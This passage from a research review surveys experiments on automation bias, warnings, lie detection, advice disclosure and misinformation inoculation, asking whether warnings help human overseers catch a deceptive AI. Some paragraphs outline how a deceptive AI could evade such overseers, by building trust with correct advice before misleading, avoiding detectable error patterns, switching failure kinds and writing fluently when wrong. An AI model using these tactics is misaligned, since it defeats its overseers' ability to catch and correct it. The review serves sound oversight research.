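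Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. Skitka's result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the best training cut commission errors by about a third but did not eliminate them.

Letting people experience an aid's failures can work much better than telling them about failures, but the protection is narrow. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and proposed a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half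 of the students. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

In the main test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% also overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced such failures. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the experienced group overlooked it. The warned group seems to have become about as good as the experienced group at catching missed faults only after experiencing a real failure during the test. These percentages are based on only about ten people per group. The experienced group's vigilance took more effort, as they looked up about 19 readings a minute during quiet periods, compared with 14 for the warned group.

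For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause. Overall, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the rate was almost the same whether or not they had experienced missing alarms in training. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment from their laboratory, in which students who had experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the aid has.

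About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had first called up all the readings they needed to refute it, so looking at the evidence was not always enough. The checking rule treats q, the chance that a check finds a fault, as a property of the check, but q also depends on how the person interprets the result.

Seeing an aid fail can also make people too distrustful. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

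In the spacecraft experiment, people distrusted only the faulty function, but Dzindolet's students also distrusted aids that worked well. This may be because the spacecraft aid had separate functions, so people could lose faith in one and keep relying on the other. The effect of the explanation suggests that a warning describing how a system goes wrong could make its errors seem understood and limited, which may lead overseers to check less.

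An AI's errors can still mislead people who have taken a longer course. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy. Some received a language model's suggestions with serious errors added in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the programme reduced the damage.

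### More checking without better decisions

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) measured both what warned people look at and what they decide. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants' suitability. The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. Two applicants were rated well despite lacking an essential requirement, and one was rated poorly because the dashboard had not recognised an academic title. The ratings appeared on the first screen, but participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

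The 28 people in the control group learned only how to use the dashboard. Another 33 learned how an AI system had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The remaining 32 learned that data-protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

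The warning about errors increased checking on some measures. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 detailed profile pages, against 8.3 in the control group. For the second job, the gap in profile pages was nearly as large but not statistically significant. The only significant differences for that job were in how much people read of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot about their personality. The warned group spent 32 seconds on these and the control group 15. None of the planted errors were in those conversations, so some of the extra effort could not have helped people find them.

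The decisions didn't improve. The warned group averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five for each job, while the control group averaged 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. Neither difference was significant. But the warned group rated its own decisions at 4.26 on a five-point scale, while the control group rated its own at 3.72. People told about their legal responsibility did not differ significantly from the control group in checking, correct choices or self-ratings.

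This is weaker evidence against warnings than it may look. All the groups scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. Across all participants, those who opened more profile pages tended to choose better, so extra checking might have helped on a harder task. The warned group also got an explanation of the AI and a direct instruction to check, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of mentioning errors. And because everyone had to pick exactly five applicants, rejecting a good applicant meant accepting a bad one, so the score can't show whether a warning makes one of these mistakes more common relative to the other.

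The rise in self-rated quality is a little worrying. If a warning makes overseers feel more thorough without making them more accurate, they and their managers may trust the result too much.

### Warnings about a biased aid

People can also keep making an aid's errors after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to judge from pictures whether fictitious tissue samples, made up of dark and light cells, were positive or negative for a disease. The correct answer depended only on which colour was more common. Some participants had recommendations from a supposed AI system that was right on 50 of 60 samples but wrong on every sample with 40% dark cells.

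In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people with the aid misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for people without it. After the aid was switched off, the first group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the group that never had it. Vicente and Matute describe this as inheriting the AI's bias. In a third experiment, some people did the task alone first, but this did not protect them, and their error rate on these samples rose from 7% to 37% once the aid was on. About 81% of participants in that experiment noticed that the aid made mistakes, but many followed it anyway.

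Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether warnings could prevent this. People first classified 60 samples, and all groups but one had the aid. Everyone then classified 25 more without it. The aid was wrong on ten of the 60 samples, all of which had the same mix of colours.

In the first experiment, 64 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make errors. Of its 198 online participants, 100 saw the warning. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new participants. Of these, 81 had both the aid and the warning, 84 had only the aid, and 78 had only the warning.

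The table gives average error rates. The mirror-image samples had the same mix with the colours reversed, and the aid was right about them. The last column covers the type of sample the aid had got wrong. The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.

| Group | People | Errors where the aid was wrong | Errors on mirror-image samples | Errors in the final phase, without the aid |
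|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 59 | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: warning, no aid | 78 | 4% | 13% | 6% |

The second experiment is the best evidence here that a general warning can help people tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. Warned people overrode 83% of the wrong recommendations, and unwarned people overrode 70%. Blanket distrust would also have made warned people override more of the correct recommendations, but both groups overrode 6% of those on the mirror-image samples. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d', the measure of discrimination, of 2.5 with the warning and 2.1 without it.

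The third experiment used the same warning and task, but the benefit almost disappeared while the aid was on. Warned people overrode 68% of the wrong recommendations and unwarned people 65%, a difference that was not significant, and sensitivity (d') was if anything slightly lower with the warning. Across the two experiments, weighted by group size, people followed 24% of the wrong recommendations with the warning and 32% without it. The best guess seems to be that the warning helps modestly, but clearly not dependably.

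Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy rate. The averages fit that conclusion, but the difference between those two groups was not significant. Within any single part of the task, the only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, in the second half of the aided phase. The earlier studies they cite had mixed results. Lacson and colleagues found that such framing changed how people used an aid. Kim and Song found that people accepted fewer recommendations when they had performance figures, but whether the figures gave errors or successes made no difference.

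People's beliefs about the aid don't explain the results well. After the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group put the aid's error rate at 27%, the "80% correct" group at 35% and the group with no information at 22%. The true rate was about 17%. So the group with the most accurate belief followed the most bad advice, and the most pessimistic group did not follow the least. Decision theory has a general warning work by raising the believed share of bad outputs. In this experiment it may have worked more by reminding people to look at the sample. (They gave their estimates only at the end, so their beliefs during the task could have been different.)

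The warning roughly halved inherited bias in the second experiment. In the third, warned people made fewer of the aid's errors in the final phase than unwarned people, 15% against 24%, but the difference was not significant. Vicente and Matute rely instead on a comparison with people who never had the aid. Unwarned people did significantly worse than that group, and warned people did not. This suggests that the warning helped, but doesn't establish it. The researchers also showed people samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the first two experiments, the warnings did not significantly reduce people's tendency to classify these samples in line with the aid's bias.

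People who were warned about the aid still did worse with it than people working alone. They got 32% of the critical samples wrong, against 4% for people without the aid. The aid helped with the mirror-image samples, but not enough to make up for this. Over all 60 samples, people made about 3.8 errors with the aid and the warning, 3.9 with the aid alone and 1.9 with no aid.

The result is also hard to apply elsewhere because people working alone were right about 97% of the time and the aid 83%, so distrusting all its advice would have improved their performance. If the aid were more accurate than its overseer, the same distrust could make performance worse. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

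When the aid was right, errors were rare and about equally common with and without a warning. But participants could see the right answer for themselves, so most would have given it whether or not they trusted the aid. The low error rates show that warned people did not start contradicting what they could see, but not how a warning would affect people's response to correct advice they can't judge for themselves.

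### Errors in plain sight

Participants in these experiments could easily find evidence of the aid's errors, except in the medical studies, which required expert judgment. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and Kupfer's recruiters could open the profiles. Vicente and Matute's participants saw the sample and the wrong label on the same screen. If a general warning often fails to make people use evidence this accessible, it is unlikely to do better when a system errs mainly where such evidence is missing.

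The errors also followed a fixed plan, and no aid in these experiments changed its behaviour when people became more careful. The biased aid was wrong about every sample of one type, so anyone who noticed the pattern could then correct for it. A system whose errors served a goal would do better to avoid such a pattern.

Learning from failures works less well against deception because people can learn only from the failures they discover. In Bahner's experiment, the experimenter gave trainees feedback so that they would notice the missing alarms. Overseers of a deceptive system would tend to discover its clumsy failures, so they would practice on faults unlike the ones they missed. The training in that experiment also protected people only against the kind of failure they had met, so a deceptive system could evade that protection if it could switch to another kind.

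Two of the experiments come close to a tactic that a deceptive AI could use, which is to earn its overseer's trust with good advice before misleading them. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct, and Vicente and Matute kept the aid's errors out of the first ten samples in their first experiment, in both cases so that people would trust the advice before the errors began. The people who then followed the bad advice had no reason to think that anyone had planned it.

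A warning about deliberate deception might make people more alert than a warning about error, but none of these warnings mentioned deception. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases, but neither label gave them any reason to suspect bad faith.

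## Experiments on suspicion of human liars, advisers and witnesses

Psychologists have mostly studied suspicion of bad faith between people. They have told participants that a speaker may be lying, that an adviser profits from bad advice, or that a lawyer's figure is not evidence. These warnings are more like a warning that an AI may deceive than warnings about automated aids are, although the deceiver is human.

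### How well people detect lies

In a typical lie detection experiment, people watch short recordings of strangers, half of whom are lying, and say who is telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges, who had no lie-detecting equipment and no training from the researchers. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

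If a lie counts as a bad output and the verdict "lie" counts as a flag, the hit rate is 0.47 and the false alarm rate is 0.39. That gives a d' of about 0.2, compared with 1.28 for the unwarned reviewer in the earlier example. These judges could barely tell lies from truths, and they leaned towards belief.

The studies differed much more in how suspicious the judges were than in how well they told lies from truths. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). The share of statements they called true was unrelated to the share they got right. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the differences come largely from the judges' threshold for calling something a lie. Blanket distrust would produce this pattern, but a comparison between studies can't show what happens when a researcher makes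 the same kind of people more suspicious.

People may be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes, or because liars give few signs of any kind. Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared these explanations in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?* and found that the weakness of the signs matters more. If they are right, correcting people's beliefs about how liars behave would help only a little.

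The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people normally believe what they hear, without considering that it might be a lie, until something prompts them to doubt it. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) summarises this truth-default theory. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as another participant in an experiment. Real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the lie is near zero.

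Asking someone "Is this person lying?" is already a warning, which complicates the comparison between warned and unwarned groups. Even the "unwarned" participants in most lie detection experiments are asked this question, so the experiments measure only the effect of further suspicion. An overseer whose job is to accept or reject outputs is in a similar position. Someone casually reading a chatbot's answer probably isn't, so a first warning might help that reader more.

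### What further suspicion does

In 1990, McCornack and Levine studied 107 unmarried couples and found that making people suspicious could substantially improve their accuracy at detecting a partner's deception, but only under certain conditions. Levine later interpreted such results differently, arguing that the effect of suspicion depends on whether people are judging truths or lies, because those who lean towards belief do well on truths and badly on lies.

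In 2011, Levine and Rachel Kim tested how suspicion affects lie detection. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 people, who judged taped interviews in which the interviewees denied cheating. Greater suspicion led to more "lie" verdicts. It raised accuracy on lies but lowered it on truths, and Levine reports that these changes averaged out, so overall accuracy did not rise.

In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) reviewed other experiments and found consistent evidence that suspicion makes people less inclined to believe, but mixed evidence on accuracy. They list several experiments in which suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy, including one by Toris and DePaulo from the 1980s. In another, suspicion reduced the accuracy of experts but not of novices. Stel and colleagues think suspicion often makes people better at recognizing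 lies but worse at recognizing truths, which would explain why studies that pooled the two found no effect.

Their own experiments suggest that suspicion can make people's judgments worse than chance. In the first, 93 students watched eight clips of people lying or telling the truth. Some had to squint, which had made people less trusting in a small pilot study, and others had to open their eyes wide. The squinting students rated truth-tellers as more deceptive than liars, as they did in a second experiment. Levine doubts that this result would generalize. Signs such as blinking carry almost no information, so relying on them should push people towards chance, not far below it. He suggests that the people in the clips may have been unusual. Some people lie smoothly and others look shifty when honest, and a small set of clips can easily contain too many of both. His objection seems right,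 and it applies equally to small studies in which suspicion appears to help.

Stel and colleagues also distinguish suspicion from distrust. A suspicious person is unsure about someone's motives and so has a reason to look for more information, while a distrustful person already expects bad motives and is less interested in finding out. A warning that an AI's motives are uncertain might therefore lead to more checking than a warning that they are bad, though none of these experiments compared two such warnings.

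Suspicion looks harmless in these averages partly because half of the statements are lies. Overall accuracy is the average of accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, weighted by the share of each, a formula that Levine and Hee Sun Park proposed in 2001. Suppose suspicion lowers accuracy on truths from 61% to 51% and raises accuracy on lies from 47% to 57%. With equal numbers of each, people are still right 54% of the time. Their overall accuracy falls from about 60% to 52% if 90% of statements are true, and rises from 48% to 56% if 90% are lies.

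### When reviewers have a document to check

Suspicion seems to help more when people can judge what someone says as well as how they say it. In *Detecting Deception in Computer-Mediated Interviewing*, Giordano, George and colleagues (2008) had 110 business students review an interview for a scholarship. The applicants had padded their applications and then defended them to an interviewer. The reviewers either listened to a recording or read a transcript, then circled anything on the application that they thought was false. Beforehand, 57 of them were told that up to 40% of job applicants have been known to lie on their résumés and applications.

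The warned reviewers found an average of 3.25 lies, compared with 1.68 for the others. They also circled more true items, 1.37 against 0.89. That difference was not significant, and Giordano and colleagues conclude that the warning had no effect on false alarms, but an increase of half is hard to dismiss in an experiment of this size. Even so, the warning seems to have done more than make reviewers distrust everything. If they had only lowered their threshold, the extra cases they flagged would have been weaker, and a smaller share of their flags would have been right. The share rose slightly, from about 65% to 70%.

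One of the three interviews contained more lies than the others, and they were easier to detect, so part of the gap between the groups could arise if they did not review each interview equally often. Every applicant had lied, so the experiment can't measure how many honest applicants a warned recruiter would turn away. Reviewers overall found only about 20% of the lies.

A similar pattern appeared when the deception was in a database. *Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2008) tested ways to make decision makers more alert to manipulated data. Classroom training had no effect. A warning that the data might be poor led people to find more errors. Adding training just before the task raised detection further but also produced more false alarms. The best detectors found only 25% of the manipulated data.

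The evidence reviewers see can matter as much as their attitude. In *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023), 81 South Korean students judged interviews with Americans. Their accuracy ranged from around 30%, well below chance, to 65%, depending on the type of question the interviewer had asked. Levine argues more generally that lie detection improves when people can check facts, assess motives and draw on what they already know. This fits the checking rule from decision theory, in which suspicion is worthwhile only if a check has a fair chance of finding the fault.

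### Advisers who reveal a conflict of interest

An adviser has a conflict of interest if they would gain from giving bad advice. Regulators often respond by requiring disclosure, which counts here as a specific warning because it names the adviser's aim. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure protects the people who get the advice.

The participants were 147 students. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds each from about three feet away. They earned more for closer guesses. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which an estimator read before guessing. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and some of their estimators could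 read about this incentive in a line of large bold type under the advice.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
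| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict made the advice worse. Advisers exaggerated by about $3 over their own private estimates when the conflict was undisclosed, and by about $7 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by roughly $2.50 more, which was not enough to offset the $4 increase. Their errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell, though the fall was just short of statistical significance.

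The average guess under disclosure, $18.14, is almost exactly the true average, but this group had the largest errors because its individual guesses were more scattered. Cain also acknowledges a flaw in the task. Nearly everyone underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth by accident, and a sensible estimator who discounted it could end up further away.

Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses. The advisers again had better information, and each stayed with the same estimator for all four rounds. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. In this experiment disclosure led to significant discounting, which tended to bring estimates closer to the true price,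 but the estimators had to correct advice that disclosure had already made more inflated.

Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations for the exaggeration. Advisers may raise the figure because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examine both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. The adaptive deceiver in the game theory models responds in the same kind of way as advisers do in the first explanation, which requires only an incentive and some knowledge of what the listener has been told. The second depends on guilt, which may have no counterpart in an AI system.

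Both explanations require that the adviser know about the warning. If an employer privately tells reviewers that a model may mislead them, the warning does not change what the model writes. An unpublished experiment that Cain describes is more relevant to that case, because it tested how people respond to the same advice with and without a warning. He and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. A third group read that it was random, and a fourth that its source "may have been trying" to influence them one way or the other. The suggestions pulled the answers strongly in their direction, and none of the statements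 about the source, whether specific or vague, made a significant difference.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that laboratory experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. They argue that the favourable results often come from set-ups that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Whether the adviser means to deceive is less clear with a doctor who has a research grant, or an AI system that misleads in only a few of its outputs. Experimenters who tell judges that a model has instructions to deceive them create a situation closer to those laboratory set-ups.

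### Following advice one distrusts

A person can believe a warning completely and still do what the adviser wants. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited passers-by, mostly in Pittsburgh, and paired them as advisers and choosers. The chooser saw the prizes for two dice, such as gift vouchers and chocolate bars, and picked one die to roll after the adviser recommended one. In a pilot study, 98% of people preferred the prizes for die A, but most of the advisers won something only if the chooser took die B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this on the advice form, and others had to keep it secret.

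The table shows how many choosers took the worse die in five experiments in which the adviser had this conflict.

| Experiment | No disclosure | Disclosure by a third party | Disclosure by the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: choice in front of the adviser | 42% | – | 76% |
| 2: larger prizes | 30% | – | 75% |
| 3: source of the disclosure | – | 53% | 75% |
| 4: what the adviser knows | – | 43% if the adviser was unaware of it, 60% if aware | 77% |
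| 5: choice in private | 12% | – | 42% |
| 5: choice in front of the adviser, then a private chance to change it | 21%, then 21% | – | 71%, then 41% |

The choosers had understood the warning. Among those whose adviser recommended die B in the first experiment, disclosure lowered trust in the advice from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale and made them more uncomfortable about refusing. The researchers compare the disclosure to a beggar's request, since "I gain if you choose B" sounds like "please choose B". Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) later described a related worry in *Insinuation Anxiety*, that rejecting the advice will look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

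The prizes were small, so people lost little by giving in to the adviser, although larger prizes did not weaken the effect. Choosing in private did weaken it, but people who chose after the adviser had left still took the worse die more often if they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest.

A reviewer presumably feels less obliged to do a program a favour, so the social pressure may largely disappear with AI. Later experiments tested the effect of disclosing a chatbot's aims to its users. The results still give another reason not to judge warnings by trust ratings, since trust in the advice fell while compliance with it rose. They also give a modest reason to put a warning in the reviewer's instructions rather than in the system's own messages.

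### Scepticism and sensitivity in court

Courts have long relied on jurors to judge who is truthful. Bond and DePaulo quote instructions that tell American jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". People who judged this kind of evidence in the laboratory had a d' of about 0.2.

Unlike liars, most mistaken eyewitnesses are sincere. A judge can warn the jury that memory is fallible and that identifications are often wrong. Psychologists who study such warnings, including Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod and Hedy Dexter, distinguish two effects. Scepticism means that jurors give less weight to eyewitness evidence in general. Sensitivity means that they are better at telling identifications made under good conditions from those made under bad ones, such as poor light or a leading police line-up.

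To tell whether a warning makes mock jurors more sceptical of all identifications or more sensitive to how strong an identification is, researchers need at least four groups. Some jurors hear a strong identification and some a weak one, each with and without the warning. Suppose that without the warning, 60% convict on the strong identification and 40% on the weak one. If the warning lowers these figures to 40% and 20%, it has made jurors more sceptical, whereas if it lowers only the second figure, to 20%, it has made them more sensitive. An experiment with only a weak identification would show the same fall from 40% to 20% in both cases, and researchers could easily report it as a success.

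Scepticism here corresponds to blanket distrust, and sensitivity to a higher d'. The match is inexact because a mock trial usually has no correct answer about who committed the crime, so the researchers score jurors on how they respond to the witnessing conditions, not on whether the witness was right. An overseer who responded to every known risk factor could score well on such a test and still miss faults that occur where no risk factor is present.

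Naming the conditions that affect a witness's accuracy makes a warning more specific, but it may not make jurors better at telling reliable witnesses from unreliable ones. A long list of the ways memory can fail may leave them thinking that no witness should be believed. To use the list well, jurors have to compare it with the facts of the case and notice when few of the problems apply. A two-page list of the ways a model can mislead could likewise leave a reviewer thinking that nothing the model says should be believed.

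A court that considers a wrongful conviction much worse than a wrongful acquittal may still want jurors to be sceptical, but their scepticism does not mean that they have become better at judging witnesses.

Mock jurors also responded to damages requests after a judge told them that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. In an experiment by Hastie, Schkade and Payne, described by Cain, the plaintiff's lawyers suggested either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, the bottom of each range. Every group received the judge's instruction, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced the effect of the request, but it clearly did not eliminate it.

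### What carries over to text from a model

People overseeing an AI have no face or voice to judge, but this probably matters less than one might expect, because faces and voices help so little in detecting human liars. In the scholarship experiment, Giordano and colleagues found no significant difference between reviewers who heard the interview and those who read it. Readers may still judge the manner of the writing, treating hesitant or clumsy prose as a sign of a fault. If a model writes equally fluently when it is right and when it is wrong, a warning that leads people to study its tone will not help them find its errors. Such a model resembles Levine's smooth liar, whose honest appearance misleads almost everyone.

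Reviewers of AI output also have some advantages over the participants in these studies. In the typical lie detection experiment, people judged 16 statements, each under a minute long and from a different stranger. An overseer may see thousands of outputs from one model, can reread them, and can often open the source or run the code. With reliable feedback about which outputs were bad, the overseer might learn where that model tends to fail. Feedback may not help, though. Cain found no sign that learning the true value of each jar helped the estimators, but they had only three rounds of feedback.

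These experiments also differ from AI oversight in their share of deceptive items. Lies made up half the statements in most lie detection experiments, and every applicant in the scholarship interviews had lied. If a deployed model misleads in 1% of its outputs, raising the false alarm rate from 3% to 5% would add about 20 wrong rejections per 1,000 outputs, with only ten deceptive outputs to catch.

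## Experiments on forewarning and inoculation against persuasion and false news

People who read news and social media see far more claims than they can check. Psychologists have therefore tested warnings that prepare people for messages they haven't seen yet, much as written instructions prepare an overseer for an AI's future outputs. Some of these experiments had thousands of participants, but the researchers disagree about whether the warnings make people more discerning or only more suspicious.

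### How an early warning might work

Forewarning means telling people, before a message arrives, that it will try to persuade or mislead them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo attributed its effect to counterarguing, in which people who know what is coming have time to prepare objections. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. It is based on what people have already learned about how advertisers and salespeople work. People who recognise a tactic can respond to it as a tactic, and a warning may help them recognise it.

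Thinking of objections and recognising persuasion tactics can both make people harder to persuade without making them better at judging whether a claim is true. A resourceful person can think of objections to a sound argument too. Recognising a tactic reveals something about the speaker's aims but doesn't settle whether the claim is true, since honest charities also use emotional appeals. A warning might even change people's views before the message arrives, and so regardless of what it says. They might harden their position, or move towards the one they expect to hear so that they don't feel gullible later.

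William McGuire's inoculation theory, from the 1960s, adds examples and rebuttals to the warning. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) defines an inoculation as a forewarning plus a "weakened dose", which is an example of the falsehood or the trick behind it, along with ways to spot and refute it. The forewarning is meant to motivate people to defend themselves, and the example is meant to make them able to. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a study of climate misinformation in which researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about the issue, gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation, and then showed them the misinformation itself. This partly protected participants against it.

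In the checking rule from decision theory, a forewarning raises p, the believed chance of a fault. Inoculation combines a specific warning with a short lesson, the refuted example, which could also raise q, the chance that a check finds the fault.

McGuire's theory was about defending attitudes that people already held. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites a meta-analysis in which inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people who had read only supportive arguments or nothing. They resisted new arguments as well as the ones that the inoculation had refuted. That is encouraging if the attack is misleading, since nobody can refute every falsehood in advance, but inoculation could also make people resist good arguments that they have never examined. Experiments that measure only attitudes can't rule this out, so experiments in which people judge a mixture of true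 and false news are more useful.

### General warnings and true headlines

Clayton and colleagues (2020) gave people a general warning about misleading information on social media. The warning reduced belief in false headlines, but also in true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) report in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that Clayton and colleagues concluded such warnings are a potential hazard because they could increase distrust of legitimate information.

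The people who get these warnings may already be too suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants told true news from false news rather well, rating true items as more accurate by more than one standard deviation, but they erred more often by doubting true news than by believing false news. The judges in lie detection experiments instead tended to believe what they heard. A warning that makes people quicker to doubt might therefore reduce bias in someone listening to a stranger but increase it in someone rating headlines.

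Doubting the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compare rejecting the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines, which leads people to refuse vaccination, with believing that 5G phone masts cause the disease, which leads some people to vandalise the masts.

Warning viewers only that deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) exist would have the same weakness. Viewers would have no new way to tell which videos are real, so they would probably doubt genuine footage as well.

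### Games that teach the tricks of false news

*Bad News* is a free online game in which players run a fake news operation. Over about 15 minutes, they try to gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques that include impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. People had played it over a million times by the end of 2022. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19 with three techniques. The UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations supported it.

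Researchers tested the games by having people rate the reliability or manipulativeness of news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing. In most of the studies, a comparison group played *Tetris* or no game. Players usually rated false news as less reliable afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the games work. But some researchers left the ratings of true news out of the main analysis, and one paper did not report them.

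Modirrousta-Galian and Higham obtained the raw data from five of these papers and analysed the true and false items together. They used a method from signal detection theory that treats each point on the rating scale as a possible threshold. Its discrimination score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance, and can be read as the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one. A separate score, from −1 to 1, measures how readily people call news false, and rises as the criterion (c) for flagging falls.

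The table gives the averages before and after the game. Where researchers tested people several times afterwards, the second figure averages those tests.

| Test | People | Discrimination | Readiness to call news false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, website visitors (2019) | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| *Bad News* (2020) | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| – *Tetris* | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
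| *Bad News*, harder headlines (2020) | 480 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.36 |
| *Bad News*, easier headlines (2020) | 480 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
| – easier headlines, no game | 760 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.06 → 0.08 |
| *Bad News*, tests over 13 weeks (2021) | 58 | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| – *Tetris* | 60 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| *Bad News*, tests over 9 weeks (2021) | 54 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
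| – *Tetris* | 56 | 0.71 → 0.71 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| *Go Viral!*, website visitors (2021) | 1,771 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, tests over 1 week (2021) | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| – *Tetris* | 235 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Every group that played one of the games became more ready to call news false, and the increase was significant in all but one. Their ability to tell true news from false hardly changed. It did improve in the *Go Viral!* experiment at the bottom of the table, but that improvement was measured a week later on a different and apparently easier set of headlines, and the *Tetris* players improved on them too.

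Across all the tests, discrimination rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played one of the games and by 0.09 in the comparison groups. The difference of 0.08 was far from significant. Readiness to call news false rose by 0.57 in the game groups and 0.16 in the comparison groups, a significant difference of 0.41. This pattern is close to blanket distrust as defined earlier. But a rough calculation from the published figures gives a wide 95% interval for the difference in discrimination, from about −0.22 to 0.38, so the games may have produced a modest improvement that the analysis could not detect.

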